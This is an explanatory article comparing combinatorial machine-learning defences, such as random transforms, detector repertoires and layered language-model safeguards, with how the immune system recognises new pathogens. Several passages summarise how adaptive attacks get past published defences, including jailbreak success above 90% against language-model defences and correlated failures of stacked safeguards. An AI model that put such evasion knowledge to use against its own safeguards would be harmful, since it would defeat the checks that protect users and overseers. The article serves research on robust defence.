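# Can Defences Built from a Few Recombined Parts Stop Attacks Never Seen Before?

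## What is an unforeseen attack, and what makes a defence combinatorial?

A combinatorial defence protects a machine learning system by combining a small set of reusable parts in many different ways. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers, detectors of malicious network traffic and the filters around language models, partly in the hope that enough different combinations will stop attacks nobody has thought of yet. The precedent is the immune system, which builds antibodies from a limited set of gene segments and still recognises pathogens the body has never met.

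The Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, is a simple example of a combinatorial defence. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) collected 25 simple ways of altering a picture, such as adding noise, zooming or reducing the number of colours. The team could defeat any one of these every time when it was used alone, according to NVIDIA's article for developers about the work, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*. So BaRT picks up to ten of the 25 at random for each incoming picture and applies them in random order before passing the picture to the classifier. An attacker has to find one change to the picture that still works whichever transformations are picked. In these tests, accuracy under attack was zero for an ordinary classifier and 36% with ten transformations. Accuracy on pictures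 that nobody had attacked fell from 76% to 65%.

What the 36% is worth depends on which attacks went into the test, and researchers have a fairly exact vocabulary for that.

### Threat models and the worst case

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. In one well-known case, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. The attacker finds such a change using the gradient, the same tool that trains the network, to measure how the network's error responds to each pixel.

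No defence holds against an attacker who may do anything, including pasting in a photograph of a real gibbon or editing the network's weights. A security claim therefore needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that it state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper also adopts a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness meets both conditions, so BaRT may hide which ten transformations it has drawn for a given picture, but not the list of 25 it draws from.

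Capabilities take the form of a set N(x), which holds every altered version of an input x that the attacker may submit. For images the usual choice is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε; mathematicians call this set an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Once N is fixed, the adversarial risk of a model f is

Risk(f, N) = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in N(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

where y is the correct label and the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula reads from the inside out. For each input, find the most damaging alteration that the threat model permits, note the loss, then average over inputs. The maximum makes this very different from ordinary testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker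 goes looking for it.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which an attacker can cause a wrong answer, and the remainder is the robust accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. It is the common measure for language models, where an attempt is a prompt and the aim may be a harmful answer. Testers usually cannot compute the maximum loss exactly for a large network, so they run the best attacks they have. Both measures therefore depend on the strength of those attacks, and a measured robust accuracy, such as BaRT's 36%, is only an upper limit on the true value.

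Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the formula to train models by choosing parameters that minimise the adversarial risk. Each round of training first attacks the current model. The attack moves the pixels of a training picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into the permitted set if it has strayed outside, and repeats. The model is then trained on the attacked picture with its correct label. This method, called adversarial training, gave 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks the team ran on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. If the adversarial risk came close to zero, almost no permitted alteration would fool the model, but this guarantee covers only the set of alterations that the designers specified before training.

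### Attacks from outside the set

Real attackers do not limit themselves to attacks that a defence has already seen. Online advertisers, for instance, alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to motivate the term "unforeseen attack", meaning an attack that the defence's designer did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. The paper's own examples include artificial fog and snow, used against models trained only on small pixel changes.

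*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a stricter definition. It distinguishes the source threat model S, which the defender trains against, from the target threat model T, which describes the actual attacker. If T lies inside S, the attacker is foreseen, and the risk under T cannot exceed the risk under S, so a good training result carries over. The attacker is unforeseen only when T strictly contains S. The risk under T is then at least as large as the risk under S, and the training result alone does not determine how much larger, though the difference can be bounded under conditions on how far the model's internal features move.

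The two definitions classify the same experiments differently. If a model is trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range and attacked with changes of up to 16/255, Dai and colleagues would call the attack unforeseen, although it is the same attack with more force. Fog alone would not qualify, because the set of foggy versions of a picture does not contain all its small pixel changes; T would have to be the union of both sets. Looser usage can also mislead. Dai and colleagues point to earlier work that trained on a broad attack, based on a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, and then tested on "unforeseen" attacks that the broad one already largely contained. The wide sense, any attack outside the threat model or attack families used to build the defence, fits most of the experiments in this field. It does not specify how far outside the new attack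 lies, so readers have to judge that from the details of each test.

### Three grades of novelty

The least novel kind of unseen attack is a new instance of a family that was in the training data, such as a known flooding attack with different packet timing. An attack from a held-out family is more novel, because researchers remove that whole type of attack from training and keep it for the test. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs against a particular defence, knowing how it works.

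In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) found that detectors of malicious network traffic performed very differently on new instances of known attack families than on families left out of training. Zaro trained four detectors on six families of attack, including floods that overload a server, port scans and password guessing, and set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of harmless traffic would raise an alarm. In the first test, Zaro altered known attacks through 42 features that an attacker can influence, at most roughly doubling a typical feature. In the second, Zaro retrained every detector six times, leaving out a different family each time, and measured how much of the missing family it caught.

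| Detector | Altered known attacks caught (worst case) | Held-out families caught (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (decision trees) | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 94.6% | 22.8% |

An altered attack stays close to the original, while a new family may lie in a different region of the data. Every detector caught floods from many machines at once even when training excluded that family, plausibly because it still included floods from a single source. Training included nothing similar to port scans, and XGBoost caught 10% of them. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of held-out port scans in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three, although only the random sampling and initialisation had changed. Zaro had planned to use altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones, with the held-out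 families as a sanity check, but the check failed and became the subject of the paper.

Some held-out families are easy to detect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects prompts designed to extract a developer's hidden instructions from a language model. AdvGuard was trained on three families of these prompts at a time and caught 99.98% of the fourth on average, with no false alarms. The most likely reason for the contrast is that only some families share a telltale feature, so a held-out score reflects the choice of families as much as the quality of the detector.

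Even a perfect score on a held-out family of attacks would not show that a defence can stop an adaptive attack. That family is a fixed sample of what people have already devised, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for whatever the defence misses. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", partly because a defence can scramble the gradient that standard attacks follow. Those attacks then fail, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them another way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, even though nearly all of the original papers had included some kind of adaptive test. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported attack success above 90% against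 most of the twelve defences it examined, whose designers had mostly reported rates near zero.

A defence that resists adaptive attackers, the highest of the three grades, can still fail against the other two. Some of Zaro's alterations were themselves adaptive, since the search queried the detector and kept whatever lowered its alarm score. For the two tree-based detectors, an exact solver went further and certified that at least 99.8% of the attacks it examined could not evade detection through any of the permitted changes. Yet one of these detectors missed a quarter of the held-out families, and the other missed three fifths. Resistance to an adaptive attacker holds only within some threat model, and a narrow model can exclude most new attacks.

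### Configurations and coverage

In a combinatorial defence, the reusable parts are called components, and a particular selection of them is a configuration. The approach is appealing because a few components give many configurations. Ten components taken three at a time give 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 configurations if order matters, or 720 / 6 = 120 if it does not, since each trio can be ordered in six ways. Order matters for transformations, because blurring a picture and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. It does not matter for filters that each inspect the same input and raise an alarm independently, so the count for those is 120.

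The number of ordered selections of k parts out of n is n!/(n−k)!, which for BaRT's ten out of 25 comes to about 12 trillion. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argue that such numbers make it very hard for an attacker to prepare, and they rank BaRT among the best defences of the time. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the attacker can sample some draws, average the gradients, and look for a single change that works against most of the sequences, instead of defeating them one by one. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tuned a defence of this type, with a pool of 33 transformations, to be as robust as they could make it. Its accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs was 70.79% under a standard attack on randomised defences and 6.34% under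 an attack they built for the purpose, although the number of configurations was the same in both tests.

The change was in the estimate of coverage, the share of possible attacks that a defence stops. Coverage can differ even when the number of configurations is the same. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and ten filters, which give 720 ordered configurations of three, and a configuration stops an attack if any of its filters does. If every filter stops the same 60 attacks, all 720 configurations together stop only those 60, as a single filter would. If each filter instead stops ten attacks, with no overlap, one configuration stops only 30, but the ten filters together stop all 100, and a random draw of three gives every attack a 30% chance of failing.

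Real components fall between these extremes, and for two of them there is an exact expression. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each component when both see the same input, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂) )

If two filters each miss 40% of attacks and their failures are independent (ρ = 0), 16% of attacks get past both. If the failures are correlated at ρ = 0.5, 28% get through, and at ρ = 1, 40% do, so the second filter adds nothing. Correlated failure is a practical worry. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a language model separately and compared which harmful requests got past each. They could not distinguish the overlap for any pair of safeguards from the overlap between two runs of the same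 attack on the model with no safeguard.

The evidence on combinatorial defences concerns four ways of putting parts together:

- A repertoire of detectors. Many simple detectors run side by side, each sensitive to a small region of possible inputs, and one match is enough to raise the alarm. This is the arrangement closest to immunity.
- A random sequence of transformations, as in BaRT. The system alters the input before a single model judges it, and the configuration changes with every input.
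- A group of models or filters that judge the same input, and then vote or give each member a veto. The members can be quite unlike one another: Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven include a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses, and probes that read the protected model's internal activity.
- Training on mixtures of attacks. The recombination happens before deployment, and what comes out is one model. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, for example, train a guard model on requests, harmful and harmless alike, that they disguise with sequences of up to three strategies from a pool of about 200. That makes roughly eight million possible sequences, but the number describes the training material, and the finished guard is a single configuration.

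## How does the immune system recognise pathogens it has never met?

The immune system makes its detectors at random, before any infection, and in such numbers that a few are likely to fit whatever arrives. It then multiplies those few and, for antibodies, improves them. The detectors are receptors, proteins on the surface of white blood cells called B cells and T cells. Each cell carries many copies of a single receptor, and B cells can also release theirs into the blood as antibodies. A receptor binds to a small patch of a molecule, called its target or epitope. For a T cell, the target is a short protein fragment displayed on another cell's surface.

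### Building an antibody

An antibody consists of heavy and light protein chains, and its binding site lies where a heavy chain and a light chain meet. People inherit the genes for these binding sites in segments, which each developing B cell assembles in the bone marrow by cutting and rejoining its DNA. This process is called V(D)J recombination, after the three types of segment: variable, diversity and joining. For the heavy chain, the cell first joins one D segment to one J segment, then adds a V segment, and discards the DNA in between. *Longitudinal analysis of drift in the circulating human antibody repertoire* (Joyce, Nemoz and colleagues, 2025) reports that humans have about 39 to 56 V segments, 23 to 27 D segments and 6 J segments, depending on the person. That allows between 5,382 and 9,072 heavy-chain combinations. Light chains have no D segments and allow 300 or 400 combinations.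 If any heavy chain could pair with any light chain, the segments alone would give two to four million antibodies.

This number is small next to BaRT's 12 trillion configurations. But most of the diversity of antibodies comes from the joints between segments, and is called junctional diversity. The enzymes that cut the DNA leave each end closed in a hairpin. Another enzyme opens the hairpin, often off-centre, which can leave a few extra letters of DNA. Other enzymes trim letters away, and one called TdT adds new letters at random, without copying them from anything. Both joints of the heavy chain fall within the loop of the binding site that usually matters most for recognition.

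We can calculate this contribution in bits, where n bits of diversity correspond to 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes. Mora and Walczak (2016), in *Quantifying lymphocyte receptor diversity*, give about 70 bits for the human heavy chain, or some 10²¹ equally likely sequences. Ten thousand segment combinations can supply at most 13.3 of those bits, even if cells used every combination equally often, so the joints must supply at least 56. *Statistical inference of the generation probability of T-cell receptors from sequence repertoires* (2012) gives a more detailed breakdown for one chain of the T-cell receptor, which cells build in the same way. Of that chain's 52 bits, 9 come from the choice of segments, about 31 from randomly inserted letters, and most of the rest from deletions.

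The usual description of antibodies as a few parts in many combinations is therefore only partly right. Recombination produces a varied set of working frameworks, and random changes where the parts join then multiply that variety far beyond what shuffling alone could produce. A defence that only reshuffles fixed components lacks this second, larger source of variety.

The cell tests the new heavy chain with a stand-in light chain before it rearranges a real one. If the finished receptor binds the body's own molecules, the cell may replace the light chain, die or become unresponsive. Joyce and colleagues estimate that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ different antibodies are possible. A human body contains about 10¹¹ B cells, according to Schlegel, von Blanckenburg de Riz and colleagues (2026) in *Real-time exploration of the billion-scale human repertoire for precursor frequency analysis*, so one person can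 hold at most one in 10,000 of the possible antibodies at a time. When Joyce and colleagues sequenced two donors again after four years, each donor's set of antibodies differed from the earlier set about as much as two strangers' sets differ. Blood samples catch only a fraction of a person's B cells, which exaggerates the turnover, but repeat samples taken at the same time resembled each other much more closely, so sampling does not explain all of the change.

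### After the first match

Before an infection, cells that match any particular target are rare. When a cell's receptor binds its target, the cell starts to divide, and its descendants carry the same receptor. This process, called clonal expansion, soon makes the matching cells a much larger share of the total. Some descendants survive as memory cells, which speed up the response to a second infection.

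B cells also refine their receptors through a process called affinity maturation. As they multiply in structures called germinal centres, their antibody genes mutate at a very high rate, and the cells whose mutated receptors bind the target better leave more descendants. Starting numbers matter too. Schlegel and colleagues cite earlier findings that a common type of B cell can dominate a germinal centre even if it binds less strongly than its rivals.

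Affinity maturation relies on random mutations, but its results are partly repeatable. Wong, Walczak and Mora (2026), in *Statistical survey of the adaptive landscapes of 10,000 antibodies*, searched the antibodies of 20 healthy people for families of B cells that had started from nearly the same receptor in different individuals. They compared about 10,000 such pairs with control pairs that used the same V segment but were otherwise unrelated. Depending on the V segment, 40% to 60% of the matched pairs shared at least one identical change to the protein, two to three times the rate in the controls. Mutations that left the protein unchanged were not shared more often than in the controls, so the tendency of some DNA letters to mutate more than others cannot explain the result. The same target probably selected the same improvements in different people.

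The random repertoire therefore only needs to contain a receptor that binds a new target well enough to start the process. Selection for tighter binding to that target then produces the finished antibody.

### How many receptors are enough?

Suppose that a randomly made receptor recognises a given target with probability p, and that the body holds R different receptors. One receptor misses the target with probability 1 − p. If the receptors succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is

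(1 − p)ᴿ ≈ e^(−pR)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. Coverage, the share of targets that at least one receptor recognises, is 1 − e^(−pR) if p is the same for every target.

Most measurements of p come from T cells. De Boer, Kesmir and colleagues (2024), in *Is the exquisite specificity of lymphocytes generated by thymic selection*, give a typical range of one in 100,000 to one in a million. If p is 1/100,000, then 100,000 receptors give one expected match, but the chance of a miss is still e⁻¹, or 37%. To reduce that chance to 10%, pR must equal ln 10 (2.303), so R must be about 230,000. Each further 230,000 receptors divide the chance of a miss by ten, to 1% at 460,000 and 0.1% at 690,000.

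The formula does not include the number of targets in the world or anyone's past exposure to them. A target that has never existed before is as likely to find a match as an old one, provided that its p is the same. The formula also omits the number of receptors that the body could have made. In *Estimating the Diversity, Completeness, and Cross-Reactivity of the T Cell Repertoire*, Zarnitsyna, Evavold and colleagues (2013) estimate that more than 10²⁰ T-cell receptors are possible, far more than any individual uses, and find that existing hypotheses cannot explain the excess. They suggest "evolutionary sloppiness", meaning that the machinery generates more variety than anyone needs and nothing has selected against it.

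Cross-reactivity, the ability of one receptor to recognise many different targets, keeps the number of T cells a person needs manageable. There are more than 10¹⁵ possible foreign protein fragments, and if each T cell recognised only one of them, a person would need over 500 kg of T cells, according to the review *Molecular mimicry in the pathogenesis of autoimmune rheumatic diseases*. De Boer and colleagues cite a human T-cell receptor that can bind over a million different fragments of ten amino acids. About 10¹³ such fragments are possible, so a million is only one in ten million. A receptor can therefore recognise a great many targets but only a tiny fraction of those possible. Petrella (2025), in *Antibodies and cryptographic hash functions*, compares this with the short codes that computers use to verify files, because endless files share each code but two given files almost never have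 the same one.

A pathogen also carries more than one target, and it escapes only if the immune system recognises none of them. The exponents then add, so the p in the formula becomes the sum of the values for the separate targets. For LCMV, a virus that immunologists study in mice, Zarnitsyna and colleagues estimate a total of 4 in 100,000. At that value, about 170,000 receptors would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of missing the virus. Having several targets to recognise also helps when some have no matching antibody. Petrella considers it likely that many individual targets are unmatched in a given person. If each target had one match on average, the formula would leave 37% of targets unmatched, but a pathogen with ten such targets would escape recognition entirely only about once in 22,000 cases.

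By this calculation, people have far more receptors than they need. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues conclude in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* (2026) that an adult has at least 100 million different T-cell receptors. Body size may explain part of the surplus. Infections often begin in one place, and the nearest lymph node has to respond with the cells it contains. Zarnitsyna and colleagues therefore argue that the formula applies to the smallest group of cells able to protect the body, and that a large animal needs many such groups.

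### The price of tolerating oneself

More cross-reactive receptors have a higher p, so fewer of them are enough. But a receptor that binds many foreign targets will probably also bind some of the body's own molecules. The body kills or silences most cells whose receptors bind its own molecules, a step that immunologists call negative selection. Computer scientists later borrowed both the name and the idea for an algorithm.

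Let S be the number of self targets. A new receptor misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ˢ, or about e^(−pS). If the body makes R₀ receptors, R₀e^(−pS) survive, and the chance that the survivors all miss a foreign target is

exp( −p R₀ e^(−pS) )

To hold this chance at some fixed level m, the body has to make

R₀ = ln(1/m) × e^(pS) / p

receptors. When p is very small, R₀ is large because each receptor recognises so little. When p is large, R₀ grows exponentially because nearly every receptor hits something of the body's own. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives pS = 1, so the cheapest value of p is 1/S, at which 37% of new receptors survive. De Boer and colleagues put S at about 100,000 for a given T cell. For a 10% chance of a miss, the numbers are then:

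| Chance p that a receptor matches a target | Survivors needed | Share that survives | Receptors the body must make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 90% | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,000 | 37% | 626,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 0.0045% | 507 million |

The body needs about four times as many attempts if its receptors are ten times more specific than the optimum, but about 800 times as many if they are ten times more cross-reactive. Erring on the side of specificity would therefore be safer, and the typical measured range of cross-reactivity does run from 1/S downwards.

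De Boer and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that evolution tuned the receptors, but they also consider another explanation. If receptors differ in how cross-reactive they are, negative selection removes the most cross-reactive ones first, so the survivors will look specific whether or not evolution tuned them. Experiments support this, since mice that display only one self target to their developing T cells end up with much more cross-reactive T cells than normal mice. In the 2024 model, p varies between receptors and both effects are possible. Selection makes the survivors more specific, but a repertoire that starts out far too cross-reactive still loses nearly all its cells.

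How much coverage people actually lose this way is less certain. Sodi and colleagues find "surprisingly limited" experimental evidence that negative selection leaves functional holes in the T-cell repertoire. Many self-reactive cells may survive but be restrained by other cells, in which case the formula overstates the loss. Petrella estimates that a new antibody matches, on average, between 0.001 and 1 of the body's own molecules. By the same formula, between 37% and 99.9% of new antibodies would match none.

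### Would a planned repertoire do better?

The coverage formula describes receptors scattered at random, so that some targets attract several matches and others none. Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014), in *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, asked which arrangement would be best. Their model treats receptors and targets as points in an abstract space of shapes, in which a receptor recognises the targets close to it. Target a has probability Qₐ of causing the next infection, and receptor r makes up a share Pᵣ of the repertoire. The chance that an encounter between target a and a random receptor leads to recognition is

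P̃ₐ = Σᵣ f(r, a) Pᵣ

where f(r, a) is the chance that receptor r recognises target a when they meet. Harm grows with the number of encounters that pass before recognition, and the optimal repertoire is the set of shares that minimises the expected harm.

In the simplest case, there is no cross-reactivity and harm is proportional to the number of encounters before recognition. Recognising target a then takes 1/Pₐ encounters on average, so the expected harm is the sum of Qₐ/Pₐ over all targets. Given that the shares Pₐ must add up to one, this sum is smallest when each Pₐ is proportional to the square root of Qₐ. A target 100 times as common as another should therefore get only ten times as many receptors, so rare targets get more than their proportional share.

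When each receptor can recognise a range of similar targets, which is called cross-reactivity, the best repertoire in the simulations broke up into separate receptor types. These were spaced at roughly the distance over which one receptor can recognise targets, with almost nothing in between, because close neighbours would mostly duplicate each other's work. Together the receptors cover the space of targets, and *Hyperuniform States of Matter* (2018) describes this coverage as much more uniform than random placement would give. Cells that bind the same target compete for it, and in Mayer and colleagues' simulations this competition alone drove the repertoire to the optimum, without central control. *How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (2018) extends the theory to a repertoire that updates after each infection. Where cross-reactivity is wide, the best update reorganises the whole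 repertoire, not just the clones that responded.

The advantage of tiling over chance is fairly small. With p = 1/100,000, covering 90% of targets would take 90,000 receptors with no overlap, or 230,000 placed at random. For 99.9% coverage, the figures are about 100,000 and 690,000. Random placement therefore needs about 2.6 times as many receptors in the first case and 7 times as many in the second, but it needs no information about the targets, whereas a planned repertoire requires the probabilities Qₐ. In versions of the model where harm levels off with time, the optimal repertoire has no receptors for the rarest targets, so it could do worse than a random one against a truly new target.

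The model predicts that two people with slightly different histories of infection will have largely different receptors but similar coverage. Joyce and colleagues' earlier survey fits the prediction of different receptors. On average, two people shared 0.95% of their sampled heavy-chain types, and all ten participants shared 0.022%. This is weak evidence for the model, because chance alone would produce the low overlap. Wong and colleagues, who used a looser definition of a shared receptor, found that the amount of sharing among their 20 people matched a simulation of random recombination followed by selection that did not depend on targets.

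Similar coverage is harder to check. Raybould, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Public Baseline and shared response structures support the theory of antibody repertoire*, point out that two antibodies with quite different sequences can bind the same target if their binding sites have a similar structure and make the same key contacts. This makes similar coverage plausible, but testing it directly would require a map of which receptors bind which targets, on a scale that nobody has yet achieved. The model also leaves out the need to avoid targeting the body's own molecules, and the simulations used spaces of only one or two dimensions.

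### Are the receptors really independent?

The formula e^(−pR) depends on the receptors failing independently. This is a reasonable approximation for any single target, because every cell recombines its DNA separately. The random simulation that reproduced the sharing in Wong and colleagues' data is based on the same idea. It doesn't matter much if some receptors are more cross-reactive than others, since the chance of a miss depends only on the sum of their individual probabilities of recognising the target. However, R must count different receptors rather than cells, because extra copies of a receptor don't improve coverage. Sodi and colleagues put the average at up to 1,000 T cells per receptor, with some receptors far more common than others.

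The more serious problem is that all the cells use the same biased process. Mora and Walczak report that the probabilities of generating different sequences for one T-cell chain span more than 20 orders of magnitude. In *Conserved heavy/light contacts and germline preferences revealed by a large-scale analysis*, Dudzic, Chomicz and colleagues (2025) studied about seven million pairs of heavy and light chains. They found that some V segments pair more often than their separate frequencies would predict, possibly because cells replace light chains that make them self-reactive. Sodi and colleagues, however, see little evidence of constraints on pairing in T cells. Tiffeau-Mayer explains in *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics*, by Bauer, Goyal and colleagues (2026), that similar receptors also tend to share targets. A target will therefore match many more receptors if it suits those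 that are commonly generated than if it suits only rare ones.

As a result, p differs from target to target, and using the average p overstates coverage. If half of all targets have p = 1.9 in 100,000 and the other half have p = 0.1 in 100,000, then 230,000 receptors would miss about 1% of the easy half and 79% of the hard half, or 40% overall. If every target had the average p of 1 in 100,000, the same number of receptors would miss only 10%. The receptors' failures are correlated, like those of filters that miss the same attacks.

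Measured values of p vary more than in this example. Sodi and colleagues report that the share of T cells able to recognise a given target ranges from 0.1 to 500 per million. With 100 million different receptors, even the lowest share gives pR = 10, so the chance of a miss is about one in 22,000. That chance reaches about one in three only when p falls to around one in 100 million. Nobody knows how many targets are that hard to match, partly because the available measurements probably favour targets that already provoke strong responses, as Zarnitsyna and colleagues note.

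## Did intrusion detectors modelled on immunity catch new attacks?

Detectors modelled on immunity caught some new attacks. The best known was LISYS, a network monitor that Hofmeyr and Forrest describe in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*. It learned only from ordinary traffic, and it detected all seven real intrusions in its first test. Most of these were scans that produced dozens or thousands of unusual connections. *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System* (Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest, 2003) reports a second test, in which LISYS almost always missed an attack of only 12 packets. The attacks in both tests were recordings of real intrusions or came from standard tools, so none were designed to evade LISYS in particular.

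### Random strings as detectors

LISYS uses an algorithm called negative selection, after the process that removes T cells which bind the body's own molecules. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, introduced it as a way to notice that a virus or an intruder has altered a file. It works as follows:

1. Cut the clean file into strings of equal length. These strings are "self".
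2. Generate random strings of the same length, and discard any that match a self string. The survivors are the detectors.
3. Keep comparing the file with the detectors. None of them matched the original, so any match means that the file has changed.

The algorithm needs a file that is clean at the start, but no examples of viruses. It cannot detect deletions, because a deletion leaves no new string to match. The detectors are entirely random, so they imitate the randomness of immune receptors and the culling that follows, but not the assembly of receptors from gene segments.

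Forrest and colleagues count two strings as matching if they agree in at least r adjacent positions. If they required the strings to be identical, each detector would catch only one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings. The strings 10110 and 00111 agree in positions two, three and four, so they match if r is 3 but not if r is 4. A smaller r makes each detector more cross-reactive, meaning that it matches more strings.

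For random strings of l symbols, drawn from an alphabet of m symbols, the chance of a match is approximately

p ≈ m⁻ʳ × [ (l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1 ]

A run of r agreements has probability m⁻ʳ. It can start at the first position, which gives the 1 in the brackets, or at any of l − r later positions. A later start counts as a new run only if the symbols just before it differ, which happens with probability (m − 1)/m. With 32-bit strings and r = 8, p is about 13/256, or 0.051; the exact value is 0.0502.

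The chance that N independent detectors all miss a random string is (1 − p)ᴺ, as it was for receptors. Forrest and colleagues aimed to miss no more than 10% of changes. This takes 46 detectors, with a predicted miss rate of 9.4%. The calculation does not depend on file size, so in theory 46 detectors can guard a file of any length.

### The cost of finding them

The hard part is finding 46 strings that match nothing in the file. A random candidate survives comparison with S self strings with probability (1 − p)ˢ, so the algorithm needs about 46/(1 − p)ˢ candidates. With eight self strings, it needs about 69, and that number doubles with every 13 or 14 strings added. At 128 strings, which is only 512 bytes of data, about one candidate in 730 survives. The formula predicts 33,561 candidates for this size, and the experiments needed 34,915 on average. A file ten times as long would need about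 2 × 10³⁰ candidates.

This explosion happens because the matching rule stays fixed while the file grows. The formula is the same as the one for self-tolerant receptors, so the value of p that requires the fewest candidates is again 1/S. If r could be adjusted to give exactly that value, the file of 1,280 strings would need only about 8,000 candidates, but it would also need nearly 3,000 detectors instead of 46. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, replaced random guessing with an algorithm that counts the permitted strings and draws detectors directly from them. Its running time grows only in proportion to the file's size, but the memory it needs roughly doubles each time r increases by one.

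To test the detectors, Forrest and colleagues replaced one self string with a random string, repeating the experiment 1,000 times for each file size. The detectors detected 91.5% of the changes with eight self strings, close to the predicted 90.6%, but 84.3% with 128. D'haeseleer and colleagues explain that as the protected data grow, the permitted detectors occupy a smaller part of the space and overlap more, so their failures are no longer independent.

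Real files were easier to protect than random ones. One test used a DOS program of 655 strings, with r = 9. The formula implies that about 100 million candidates are needed to produce ten detectors, but Forrest and colleagues needed about 7,300, probably because strings from a real program resemble one another, so a candidate that doesn't match one tends not to match others. Ten detectors then caught an infection by the Timid virus in all 100 trials, and even two caught it in 73%. The virus added or changed about 76 strings, and one match was enough to reveal it. Small changes were much harder to catch. In a different program, 50 detectors caught the alteration of a single instruction in only 38% of trials.

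### Holes

More detectors cannot fix every miss, because some foreign strings have no permitted detector at all. D'haeseleer and colleagues call these strings holes, and a hole is easy to construct by hand. Take strings of three bits, set r = 2, and protect 010 and 111. A detector that catches the foreign string 011 must share either its first two bits or its last two, which leaves three candidates:

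- 010, which is a protected string.
- 111, which is the other protected string.
- 011, which matches 010 in the first two bits.

The algorithm discards all three, so no detector can catch 011. The same happens with 110. These two strings are holes, and the other four foreign strings are detectable.

Both holes are recombinations of protected data. For example, 011 has the first two bits of 010 and the last two of 111. In general, if two protected strings agree over r − 1 adjacent bits but differ on both sides of them, swapping their ends produces two holes. Here recombination helps the attacker, because new data made from pieces of normal data can escape every detector.

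The number of holes depends heavily on r. For 250 random 32-bit strings and r = 8, D'haeseleer and colleagues counted 518 million holes, or 12% of all possible strings, so no number of detectors could bring the miss rate down to 10%. With r = 11 there were only 2,649 holes. But each detector matches fewer strings when r is higher, and reaching the 10% target took 313 detectors even when an algorithm placed them to overlap as little as possible. With r = 9, 76 detectors were enough.

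Forrest and colleagues hoped to make up for weak detection on one computer by giving each computer its own random set of detectors. If each set independently misses half of all changes, four sets together miss only one in 16. Holes, which are changes that no valid detector can match, undermine this plan. They depend on the protected data and the matching rule, not on which detectors are drawn, so every computer with the same data and rule has the same holes.

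One remedy is to reorder the bits differently on each computer. If a second computer swaps the last two bits in the example above, the protected strings become 001 and 111, and the two holes become 011 and 101. The detectors 010 and 100 are now permitted, and they catch both of these holes. But Esponda, Forrest and Helman (2004) show in *A Formal Framework for Positive and Negative Detection Schemes* that some holes survive every reordering. For example, if the protected strings are 001, 010 and 100, the string 000 is a hole in any order, because any two of its zeros also appear in the same positions in one of the protected strings.

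Holes can be useful because they lie close to normal data, so a monitor that ignores them will tolerate small, harmless variations. They are a greater worry for virus detection, because viruses and ordinary programs consist of the same kinds of machine instructions. D'haeseleer and colleagues therefore expect viral code to fall into holes more often than random strings do.

### LISYS on a real network

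A network's normal traffic keeps changing, so there is no fixed clean copy to protect. Hofmeyr and Forrest's system, LISYS, therefore gives its detectors a life cycle. It encodes the start of each connection as 49 bits, which record the two computers involved, the direction and the type of service. Each of 50 computers holds 100 random detectors, with r = 12. A new detector is tested for four days and deleted if it matches anything in that time.

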